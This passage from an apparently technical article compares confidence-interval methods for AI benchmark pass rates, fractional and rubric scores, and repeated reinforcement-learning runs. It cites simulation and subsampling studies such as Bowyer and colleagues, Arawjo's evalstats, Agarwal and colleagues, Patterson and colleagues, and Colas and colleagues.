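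Such a bound makes sense when a false assurance would do serious harm and the evaluator can either accept a wide interval or run many more tasks. For most comparisons of average scores, the interval would be too wide to support many conclusions.

### Where theory favours a bootstrap

The standard error of a plain average has a simple formula, and Hesterberg sees no practical advantage in using a bootstrap standard error instead in a t interval. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard errors are hard to derive, such as a correlation, a ratio of two averages or the output of a long chain of calculations. At Google, Hesterberg's colleagues bootstrapped an estimate of advertising effects calculated using two regression models, because a formula would have been difficult to work out and would have needed revising whenever the models changed.

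Symmetric intervals can also be badly wrong for such quantities. DiCiccio and Efron analysed immune-cell counts for 20 patients before and after a year of treatment. The before and after counts had a correlation of 0.72. If the counts are normally distributed, the exact 90% interval for the true correlation is 0.47 to 0.86. The standard symmetric interval was 0.55 to 0.90. BCa matched the exact interval to two decimal places with resamples drawn from a fitted normal distribution, but gave 0.55 to 0.85 with resamples drawn from the 20 patients' data, so much of its success came from the normal model.

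The ordinary bootstrap still works poorly for some statistics. The median of a small sample depends on a few scores near the middle, so the distribution of resampled medians is jagged, though the percentile interval for a median works tolerably well. The ordinary bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum, such as the best score among several training runs.

The bootstrap-t also works well for the mean of a skewed quantity with no upper limit, such as cost or completion time, when the sample is reasonably large. For exponential data, Hesterberg found that it needed 101 observations to bring the miss rate on each side to between 2.25% and 2.75%. A t interval with an explicit skewness correction needed 220, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary t interval 4,815. Exponential data suit the bootstrap-t very well, so costs with a heavier tail are likely to need more than 100 observations.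 With much smaller samples, every interval he tried missed too often on the side of the long tail.

With a large sample, a second-order correction may also be too small to matter. Hesterberg's main example is 1,664 telephone repair times with a mean of 8.41 hours. The t interval extended 0.701 hours on each side of the mean. The bootstrap-t interval extended 0.646 hours below it and 0.762 hours above, and the percentile interval made about a third of that adjustment. The t interval would lie entirely below the true mean 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%, which mattered in a dispute over financial penalties that involved hundreds of statistical tests. But the difference of less than four minutes at the upper end would matter little to someone who only wanted to know how long repairs take.

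## Tests on simulated and subsampled benchmark scores

Researchers measure these coverage errors for AI evaluation scores in two ways, because theory alone does not establish how large they are. Some generate artificial scores from a distribution with a known mean. Others take a system's results on a large benchmark, treat their average as the true mean, and draw small samples from those results.

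### The case for the normal interval

Miller recommends the normal interval, which the central limit theorem justifies for any score with finite variance if there are many questions. Evaluators often bootstrap the standard error instead, and Miller gives OpenAI's evaluation software as an example. Miller sees no need for the bootstrap unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

Miller does not say how many questions count as many, but is writing about large evaluations. Miller calculates that an evaluator would need 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. At that size, the normal and t intervals are practically identical.

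Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the normal interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They object that many evaluations are much smaller, including parts of large ones. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 difficult mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, so scores reported by category come from tiny samples.

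### Simulated pass rates

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each pass rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all. They computed several kinds of interval from each dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true pass rate. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds changed these coverage rates by only about 0.001.

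With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time. The interval extended 1.96 standard errors on each side, but if the normal approximation were accurate, 1.78 would have given the same coverage. The percentile bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples, also fell well short of 95%, and with fewer items both methods covered the true rate even less often.

About 2 percentage points of the 2.5-point shortfall at 100 items come from datasets in which every item passes or every item fails. In those datasets, the normal and bootstrap intervals shrink to a point and miss the true rate. When all pass rates are equally likely, so are all numbers of passes from 0 to n. The chance of such a dataset is therefore 2/(n + 1), which is 50% with 3 items, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100.

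When every item has the same score, the estimated standard error is zero, so Student's larger multiplier still gives an interval of zero width. For ten items and uniformly distributed pass rates, an exact calculation gives average coverage of 77% for the normal interval and 79% for the t interval. Bowyer and colleagues tried t only for the difference between two models, where it improved coverage but produced intervals wider than 1 in very small samples.

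They also show the problem in real results. LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, published a 20-question test in which a model must type strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. For some models the normal interval had no width, and for others it extended below 0% or above 100%. The upper end passes 100% whenever a model gets 17, 18 or 19 questions right. The same faults appeared in the results of many models on a mathematics competition with 15 problems, where the bootstrap intervals also had no width.

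Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that better methods are just as easy to use, do no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones. They decline to name a threshold sample size because whether a sample is large enough depends on the context, and an evaluator cannot easily tell in advance. Their argument is convincing for pass/fail scores, where the better methods need only the number of passes and the number of items. They did not test averages of fractional or rubric scores, so the argument does not settle which method to use for those.

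### The Wilson interval

The normal interval for a pass rate estimates the standard error from the observed rate p̂. The Wilson interval asks a different question of each possible true rate p: if p were correct, would p̂ lie within 1.96 standard errors of it? The standard error in this test is the one that p implies, √(p(1 − p)/n). The interval consists of every p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n, with z = 1.96.

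Solving this quadratic for p gives the two ends:

{ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ] } / (1 + z²/n).

For 20 passes out of 20, p̂ = 1 and z² = 3.84. The centre is (1 + 3.84/40) / (1 + 3.84/20) = 0.919. The term p̂(1 − p̂)/n is zero, which leaves only z²/(4n²), so the half-width is 1.96 × (1.96/40) / 1.192 = 0.081. The interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. A system with a true pass rate of 83.9% would pass all 20 items about 3% of the time, so a perfect score is fairly strong evidence against a rate that low.

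When every item passes, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). It therefore takes 73 passes out of 73 for the lower end to reach 95%, and 381 out of 381 for it to reach 99%.

### Bayesian intervals for pass rates

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution for the pass rate and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all pass rates as equally likely, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or Wilson's.

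They also tested the Clopper-Pearson interval, which includes every pass rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of the observed number of passes or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of that number or fewer. Its coverage is at least 95% for every true pass rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.

| Interval | 18 passes out of 20 | 20 passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
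| t | 75.6% to 104.4% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 75% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |

With 18 passes, the lower ends of the first three intervals are within two percentage points of one another. The Wilson and Bayesian lower ends are five to seven points further down. If a developer required a lower end above 70%, the system would pass with t or the bootstrap and narrowly fail with Wilson.

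In the main simulation, the Bayesian interval's coverage was close to 95% at every sample size. This was expected, because the simulation drew the true pass rates from the same distribution that the prior assumes, which mathematically guarantees that a 95% Bayesian interval has an average coverage of exactly 95%. The result shows that the code works, but it is little evidence of the interval's coverage when pass rates follow a different distribution.

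Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further simulations in which the true pass rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83% while the analysis kept its uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem soon faded as the number of items grew. Fixing the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% gave similar results. These checks are reassuring for most pass rates, but they included rates above 95% only when the random draws happened to produce them.

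The uniform-prior interval can fail badly for nearly perfect systems. A system with a true pass rate of 99.9% gets 20 passes out of 20 in 98% of samples. The interval then ends at 99.88%, so it almost never contains the true rate. The Wilson interval avoids this because it includes 100% after a perfect score. Another remedy is to use the 95% of the posterior distribution where the density is highest, which gives an interval from 86.7% to 100% after 20 passes out of 20.

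### F1 scores for a whole test set

The F1 score has a second use besides measuring the overlap between two answers. In a task such as finding relevant documents, it summarises the errors over the whole test set:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of relevant items found, FP the number of irrelevant items wrongly selected and FN the number of relevant items missed. This is a ratio of counts, so the formula for the standard error of an average does not apply. A standard approximation for smooth functions, the delta method, gives

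SE = √[ F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) ].

With 8 relevant items found, 2 wrong selections and 2 misses, the F1 score is 0.80 and its standard error is 0.098. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant items correctly left out, so adding a thousand easy irrelevant documents to the test set would not make the F1 score more precise.

The bootstrap needs no special formula for F1, but Bowyer and colleagues found that percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage, though they again benefited from a prior that matched the simulation. The bootstrap's low coverage does not depend on that prior. It occurs because a sample that happens to contain no errors can only produce resamples with no errors.

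### The evalstats simulations

In September 2026, Arawjo published a much broader comparison of intervals. It supports evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a statistical method according to the type of score and the number of items. The simulated scores came from 39 distributions:

- Pass/fail scores had one of 12 true pass rates: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 92%, 95% or 98%.
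- Fractional scores came from 14 distributions between 0 and 1. Some were flat or symmetric and others strongly skewed. Two had 70% of their scores at exactly 0 or exactly 1.
- Rubric scores from 1 to 5 came from 13 distributions, made by rounding normally distributed values. In some, most scores were close to one end of the scale, and in others half were low and half were high.

For each combination of distribution and sample size, Arawjo drew 2,000 samples and counted how many intervals contained the true mean. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over the distributions of each type. The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to every resampled score, which makes its intervals wider than those of the percentile bootstrap.

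| Method | Pass/fail, n = 15 | Pass/fail, n = 100 | Fractional, n = 15 | Fractional, n = 100 | Rubric, n = 15 | Rubric, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 86.2% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| t | 72.2% | 91.4% | 87.9% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| BCa | 67.8% | 92.9% | 87.4% | 94.7% | 92.1% | 94.1% (n = 50) |
| Bootstrap-t | 59.8% | 87.5% | 88.8% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
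| Smooth bootstrap | 72.2% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | – | – | – | – |
| Logit-t | – | – | 95.4% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.2% |

Coverage stayed close to 95% throughout for the Wilson interval and the logit-t interval, a t interval that allows for the limits of the scale. For pass/fail scores with 15 items, the t interval's coverage was about 3 percentage points better than the percentile bootstrap's and 23 points worse than Wilson's. For fractional scores, it was about 2 points better than the bootstrap's and 7 or 8 points worse than logit-t's. Replacing the bootstrap with t in these cases therefore gives only a small part of the possible improvement.

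The exception is rubric scores, for which the t interval was already nearly correct at 15 items. These scores take only five values, but most of their distributions are not very skewed. The percentile bootstrap's 92.1% coverage is what its narrowness alone would produce with normally distributed scores.

The more sophisticated bootstraps helped little. For fractional scores with 15 items, the bootstrap-t was one point better than the ordinary t interval, although in theory its error shrinks faster as the sample grows. For pass/fail scores, it was the worst method. In theory, its interval for such scores is often infinitely long, but the average width here was 0.18, so the software must have discarded or replaced the infinite values.

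Arawjo now warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, but an earlier release of evalstats used the smooth bootstrap by default to compare prompts on scores other than pass/fail. The new study found that the smooth bootstrap kept adequate coverage for these comparisons, but its intervals became too conservative as samples grew. The package now reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

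### How much the averages hide

The t interval's 72.2% coverage is an average over 12 pass rates, and at most of them its coverage is not close to 72%. With 15 items there are only 16 possible results, so the binomial distribution gives the exact coverage at each pass rate.

| True pass rate | Chance that all 15 results agree | Coverage of t | Coverage of Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 74% | 26% | 96% |
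| 5% or 95% | 46% | 54% | 96% |
| 92% | 29% | 71% | 97% |
| 10% or 90% | 21% | 79% | 94% |
| 20% or 80% | 4% | 96% | 98% |
| 30% or 70% | under 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | under 1% | 96% | 96% |

These exact values average 72.3% for t and 95.6% for Wilson over the 12 rates, which agrees with the simulation. The t interval works well for pass rates between 20% and 80%, even with 15 items. It fails near 0% or 100%, almost always on samples in which every item has the same result. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates are outside the 20% to 80% range. Without them, the average for t would have been about 96%.

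For pass/fail scores, the t, percentile, BCa, smooth and bootstrap-t intervals all had a minimum coverage of 16.6% across the combinations of pass rate and sample size. This occurred with samples of ten items and a true pass rate of 2% or 98%. A system with a 2% pass rate fails all ten items 82% of the time. Each of these methods then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so its coverage can be no higher than about 18%.

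The Wilson interval has an advantage even at moderate pass rates. For 7 passes out of 15, the t interval runs from 18% to 75%, while the Wilson interval runs from 25% to 70% and is about a fifth narrower. Both methods have 96% coverage at a true pass rate of 50%.

Part of the small coverage gap between t and the percentile bootstrap comes from the particular pass rates chosen. With 15 items, a bootstrap interval can end at exactly 20% or 80%, because these are 3 and 12 passes out of 15. The bootstrap's average coverage is 71.7%, almost the same as for t, if an interval that ends exactly at the true rate counts as containing it, and 69.3%, close to the simulated 69.4%, if it does not.

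The choice of pass rates also makes the Wilson interval look slightly better than it is. Its lowest coverage in the simulation was 90.8%, but its coverage is lower at some rates that Arawjo did not include. For example, with a true pass rate of 99% and 15 items, a single failure gives a Wilson interval that ends at 98.8%, just below the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when every item passes, which happens 86% of the time. The t interval contains the true rate only 14% of the time in this case, so Wilson is still far better.

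An evaluator who needs at least 95% coverage at every pass rate can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. In the simulations, it averaged 97.6% coverage and was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives more weight to pass rates near 0% and 100%, performed about as well as Wilson on average. Arawjo recommends Wilson mainly to avoid mixing Bayesian and other methods.

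### The logit-t interval

Fractional scores have no equivalent of the Wilson formula, because their mean does not determine their variance. The logit-t interval keeps the ordinary standard error and changes the scale. The logit, or log-odds, of a number p between 0 and 1 is ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over all real numbers. A small change in the average changes its logit by about 1/[x̄(1 − x̄)] times as much, so the usual form of the interval on the new scale is

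L ± t × SE / [x̄(1 − x̄)], with L = ln[x̄/(1 − x̄)].

Converting each endpoint back with 1/(1 + e^(−endpoint)) gives an interval that always lies between 0 and 1. For a rubric from 1 to 5, the evaluator first subtracts 1 from each score and divides by 4, then multiplies the final endpoints by 4 and adds 1.

The ten episode scores have an average of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.073. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386, and the margin on the logit scale is 2.262 × 0.073/0.16 = 1.032. This gives an interval from 0.354 to 2.419, which converts back to 0.588 to 0.918. The ordinary t interval was 0.635 to 0.965. The new interval has almost the same width but is about 0.047 lower. Its lower end is below 0.60, so an agent that had to show a mean above 0.60 would now fail.

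The shift resembles the skewness correction from the Edgeworth expansion, but it depends on how close the average is to a limit of the scale, not on the sample's skewness. The logit-t interval moves towards the middle of the scale, which is usually the right direction, since scores that average 0.9 have much more room below them than above. It also doesn't require estimating skewness from 15 scores, which may be why logit-t did better than BCa and the bootstrap-t.

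The Wilson interval shifts in the same way. In large samples, its centre lies about 1.92 × (1 − 2p̂)/n from the observed pass rate. The first-order skewness correction is 1.45 × (1 − 2p̂)/n, so the Wilson shift is about a third too large. For a system that usually passes, this makes the lower end of the interval slightly too low on average.

Logit-t also needs a rule for samples in which every score is the same. The standard error is then zero, and if every score is 1, the logit is infinite. Arawjo switches to the Clopper-Pearson interval when the width would be zero.

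### Small samples from real benchmarks

Simulated distributions may be more or less extreme than real ones, so Arawjo also used stored results from real evaluations. One set covered 15 model-benchmark pairs from OpenEval, a public collection of item-level results. For the other, Arawjo ran six models on nine well-known benchmarks, leaving out one combination on which the model scored almost zero. Arawjo treated the average over each full benchmark as the true value and computed the intervals from small random subsets of its items.

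| Method | Pass/fail, n = 15 | Pass/fail, n = 100 | Fractional, n = 15 | Fractional, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 85.5% | 95.3% | 91.6% | 96.4% |
| t | 86.1% | 95.3% | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| Wilson | 96.1% | 96.2% | – | – |
| Logit-t | – | – | 95.9% | 97.0% |

The methods ranked in the same order as before, but their coverage fell short of 95% by much less. With 15 pass/fail items, t was about 9 points short instead of 23. It differed from the bootstrap by only 0.6 points, about the difference that the exact calculation gives when an interval ending at the true rate counts as containing it. At 100 items, every method in the table reached 95%.

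Coverage is probably above 95% at 100 items because the sample contains so much of the benchmark. A sample of 100 different items from a benchmark of 500 includes a fifth of the items that define the true average. The sample average therefore varies about 10% less than the standard error indicates, and the intervals are wider than they need to be. As a result, the tests at 100 items somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work for an evaluator who wants the mean over all similar tasks.

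The real data included dozens of pass/fail records but only five with fractional scores, and two of those five used the same measure of word overlap for summaries of news articles. Arawjo found no large benchmark with suitable rubric scores, so t and logit-t were shown to perform well on rubrics only in simulations. All these tests draw items independently, but real items often come in groups from the same source.

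### Coverage and width

Coverage alone would favour a method that always gave very wide intervals. Arawjo also reports the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true mean. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true mean and the nearer end of the interval. Lower scores are better. The table averages over all the simulated distributions and sample sizes.

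| Score type | Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 0.183 | 0.436 |
| Pass/fail | t | 83.7% | 0.205 | 0.454 |
| Pass/fail | Wilson | 95.3% | 0.209 | 0.244 |
| Fractional | Percentile bootstrap | 90.7% | 0.127 | 0.187 |
| Fractional | t | 91.4% | 0.138 | 0.192 |
| Fractional | Logit-t | 95.1% | 0.144 | 0.169 |
| Rubric, 1 to 5 | Percentile bootstrap | 93.5% | 0.689 | 0.907 |
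| Rubric, 1 to 5 | t | 94.7% | 0.751 | 0.919 |
| Rubric, 1 to 5 | Logit-t | 95.6% | 0.736 | 0.853 |

The t interval had slightly better coverage than the percentile bootstrap for all three types, but the bootstrap had slightly better interval scores. The same happened with the real benchmark results. The t interval is wider on both sides, while the bootstrap interval shifts part of the way towards the longer tail. The better choice therefore depends on how much an evaluator minds extra width.

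Wilson and logit-t intervals did better than both on either measure, without being much wider. For fractional scores, logit-t intervals were on average 4% wider than t intervals. For rubric scores, they were 2% narrower but contained the true mean more often.

### Rare failures in fractional scores

For fractional scores, the lowest coverage in any combination of distribution and sample size was 37.4% for the percentile bootstrap, 37.6% for t and 90.4% for logit-t. None of the 14 distributions describes a system that almost always does well and very occasionally fails completely, so the 90.4% minimum for logit-t may not apply to such a system.

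Suppose an agent scores between 0.97 and 1.00 on 98% of tasks and 0 on the other 2%. If its good scores are spread evenly over that range, its true mean is about 0.965. A sample of 15 tasks has a 74% chance of containing no failures. When this happens, every score is at least 0.97, and the t, percentile bootstrap and logit-t intervals lie entirely above the true mean, so none of them can have more than about 26% coverage.

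Logit-t uses the limits of the scale, but this does not help here because its standard error still comes from the 15 observed scores. The Clopper-Pearson fallback does not help either, because the scores are not identical and the interval's width is slightly above zero.

An evaluator who suspects such failures can count them separately. If none of 15 tasks is a complete failure, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to about 20%. Reporting this interval next to the average score shows readers that the sample is too small to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

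## Evidence from repeated reinforcement-learning runs

Reinforcement-learning researchers can study rare failures directly by training the same algorithm many times with different random seeds. After several hundred runs, the average final score is close to the algorithm's true mean. Researchers can then use these runs in place of the full benchmark from the earlier tests, drawing small samples and counting how many of the resulting intervals contain the average of all the runs. The scores are real and include any failures the algorithm produces.

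Collecting many repeated runs takes a lot of computing. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained agents 18,200 times on Atari video games, which took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of processor time. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, used much simpler tasks and ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 tasks, about 37 million runs in all.

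### Why extra episodes cannot replace runs

Suppose a researcher trains an algorithm R times and tests each trained agent on E episodes. Write v for the variance between runs in expected score, and w for the average variance between one agent's episodes. As an estimate of the algorithm's mean score, the overall average has variance

v / R + w / (R × E).

More episodes reduce only the second term, which comes from variation between episodes. If the standard deviation is 0.10 between runs and 0.30 between episodes, testing one agent on 1,000 episodes gives an apparent standard error of 0.0095. The actual standard error for the algorithm's mean is about 0.10, more than ten times as large, because it includes variation between runs. Ten runs with ten episodes each lower the actual standard error to 0.044 with a tenth as many episodes in total.

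*When Do Options Help?* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn reusable sequences of actions, removes episode noise in its smaller tasks by calculating each trained agent's expected score exactly rather than estimating it from test episodes. It still uses 350 training runs per setting, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between runs. Agarwal and colleagues average 100 test episodes after each training run and count the average as one observation.

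Publishing the random seeds used in training doesn't guarantee that someone else will get the same scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm with 100 seeds, then repeated the runs with the same seeds. The two sets of scores were barely correlated, because calculations on graphics processors are not fully repeatable.

### A failure in one run out of twenty

Patterson and colleagues used 250 runs to estimate the true mean score of the DQN algorithm on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5% of the runs scored very low and the rest scored well, so a sample without any of the low scores overestimates the mean and underestimates the spread. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no low-scoring runs.

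For one sample of ten good runs, four of the plotted intervals, including the t interval and the percentile bootstrap, lay entirely above the true mean. A Bernstein interval, one of the guaranteed bounds for scores with a known range, contained the true mean but covered most of the range of possible means. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with Bernstein intervals, compared with 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

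Neither t nor the bootstrap can reveal a failure that isn't in the sample, because both use only the observed scores. Suppose good runs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while one run in twenty scores 0.10. The true mean is then 0.86. Ten typical good runs give a t interval of 0.886 to 0.914 and a percentile bootstrap interval of about 0.888 to 0.912. The lower end of the t interval is less than 0.003 below that of the bootstrap interval, but still 0.026 above the true mean.

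Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 for an accurate estimate of the mean. But at a failure rate of 5%, the chance of seeing no failures is 36% in 20 runs and 21% in 30. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The figure of 20 comes from a case in which 250 runs had already exposed the failures, so a researcher with 20 good runs of a new algorithm can't rely on it. After 20 runs without a failure, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is still 0% to 16%.

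Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried, including PuddleWorld. In a lunar-landing task, some agents flew off and collected huge penalties until the time limit ended the episode. In a task with a cliff, some got permanently stuck in a corner, and a few learned to jump off the cliff every time.

Time limits can hide such failures. Early versions of the Mountain Car driving task had no short limit, and a typical agent needed a few thousand steps to finish its first episode. A later version capped episodes at 200 steps. When Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps for one algorithm, the shorter limits made its average look better and its runs look much more alike. A confidence interval computed from the shortened episodes would be narrow but would describe performance on an easier task.

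### The advice to use the bootstrap by default

Patterson and colleagues defend their default by arguing that the bootstrap needs few assumptions about the distribution, although it needs more data to give tight intervals.

With few runs, the percentile bootstrap has the opposite fault of producing intervals that are too narrow. The PuddleWorld example also shows it failing for lack of data. The advice to use the bootstrap by default is reasonable for the 30 or 50 runs that Patterson and colleagues use in many of their examples, where the bootstrap and Student's t intervals have similar widths and the bootstrap partly allows for skewness. With three or five runs, following that advice would often make results look more precise than they are.

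They also suggest reporting a tolerance interval, a range that contains a chosen share of future runs with a chosen level of confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it does not shrink towards a point as runs accumulate. One version, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, needs 46 runs before the lowest and highest scores enclose 90% of future runs with 95% confidence. A user who will train an agent only once may care more about this range than about the mean.

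### Five runs per algorithm

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of five training runs of the same program, DDPG, on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. Two methods gave a false positive, finding a significant difference between the sets: Welch's t-test, which allows the sets to have different variances, and a percentile bootstrap interval for the difference. The p-value was 0.031, and the bootstrap interval ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

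In a second example, the choice of method changed the conclusion. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1), and the corresponding interval runs from about −360 to 3,130. The bootstrap interval was 795 to 2,692, which excludes zero. (The standard deviations imply a lower end near 75, so the printed 795 may be a misprint, but 75 would also exclude zero.) After five more runs of each version, both methods showed a difference.

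The bootstrap was right here, but with five runs it produces too many false positives. To measure how often this happens, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one version, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested the groups against each other, so any significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found one about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. With normally distributed scores, the narrowness of the bootstrap's intervals would alone produce a rate of about 12%, which is enough to explain the result. The scores appeared to have two peaks, which may be why Welch's test also exceeded 5%. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

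They raised this minimum to 50 in a follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). The paper tests several methods on simulated scores and on 192 real runs each of two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3. The table below shows how often two of the methods detected a true difference of one standard deviation between normally distributed scores. The last column shows how often the bootstrap's narrow intervals lead to a false positive when there is no difference.

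| Runs per algorithm | Welch's test detects the difference | Bootstrap detects the difference | Approximate false-positive rate of the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 27% | 46% | 12% |
| 10 | 55% | 65% | 8% |
| 20 | 86% | 89% | 6% |

The bootstrap finds more true differences mainly because it also finds more false ones. By 20 runs, it finds only slightly more of either. At 50 runs, its predicted false-positive rate is about 5.5%, so whether the minimum should be 20 or 50 runs depends mostly on how many extra false positives a researcher will accept.

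Welch's test did best overall, but when one algorithm's scores were strongly skewed and the other's were not, its false-positive rate could reach about 10% and stayed high in large samples. Colas and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold, such as a p-value below 0.01, when the scores may be far from normal. This makes true differences harder to detect, and with five runs the test can already detect only very large ones. SAC and TD3 differed by 0.93 standard deviations, and detecting that difference with 80% probability took 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm.

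### Averages over many games

Agarwal and colleagues studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which each agent gets only two to three hours' worth of play to learn a game. They rescaled the scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs per game.

Their intervals use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as there are, with replacement.
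2. Combine the drawn scores from all 26 games into one overall figure, such as the mean.
3. Repeat many times (they use 50,000 resamples) and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Every resample contains all 26 games, so the interval describes only new training runs on those games, not performance on other games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games of a larger Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider because scores vary greatly between games.

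Researchers tested bootstrap intervals by training an algorithm called DER 200 times on each game. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of those runs, computed an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the score for all 200 runs. For overall scores, percentile intervals performed well with about 10 runs per game, and in some cases with five, but were too narrow with three. BCa intervals did worse than percentile intervals, although they have better theoretical properties in large samples.

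For the mean score on a single game, coverage close to 95% required at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games it was still too low at 30, because DER's scores on most games were skewed, had long tails or had several peaks. An average over 26 games is much closer to normal, and 26 separate estimates of spread are together more reliable than one, so the normal multiplier of 1.96 is nearly right even with few runs per game. This doesn't hold if a few games dominate the mean. On a larger Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, *James Bond*, on a scale where 1 is human level.

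Adding games doesn't remove the other source of narrowness, the factor of √[(n − 1)/n], because n is the number of runs per game. For a mean over many games, a nominal 95% interval therefore has coverage of about 89% with 3 runs, 92% with 5 and 94% with 10, consistent with the pattern Agarwal and colleagues found. They suggest using a higher nominal level with three runs. For a mean, a nominal level of about 98.4% would give 95% coverage, as would multiplying the distance from the average to each end of the 95% interval by √(3/2) ≈ 1.22.

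*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses this stratified bootstrap with three runs per Atari game. Its intervals for the mean are therefore about 18% too narrow.

Measured coverage is too high when the sample is a large share of the bank, as in Arawjo's tests on real benchmarks. With 50 of the 200 runs, a correct 95% interval would contain the bank's average nearly 98% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues saw coverage above 95% with 50 or more runs and attributed it to the finite bank. With ten runs, the increase is less than one percentage point.

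In some published comparisons, the way researchers chose the score mattered more than any confidence interval. The published score for one algorithm, CURL, used the highest of ten evaluations made during training instead of the final one, and no interval around that score could have corrected for this. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published score. Their own runs of both algorithms, scored alike, also strongly favoured DER.

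### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising a benchmark with the interquartile mean, or IQM. To calculate it, a researcher pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest 25% and the highest 25%, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs of each, the IQM is the average of the middle 130 of 260 scores.

The IQM has practical advantages over the mean and the median. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean. The size of those scores doesn't affect the median of the 26 game averages, but the median is imprecise and, in small samples, biased. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median needs 50 to 100 runs per game to be reliable, and the IQM needs far fewer.

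But the IQM estimates a different quantity from the mean. In the earlier example, where one run in twenty scores 0.10 and the rest average 0.90, the true mean is 0.86 and the IQM is about 0.90. If the failure rate rose to 20%, the mean would fall to 0.74, while the IQM would hardly change. An interval for the IQM can therefore have perfect coverage and still not reflect the failures.

Patterson and colleagues therefore accept the IQM for collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games can distort the mean, and they add that Agarwal and colleagues intended it for this use. They do not accept it as a way to reduce the number of runs on a single task. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform poorly, but for genetic reasons. Someone who discards an algorithm's worst runs usually has no comparable reason, since the failures are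 part of how the algorithm behaves.

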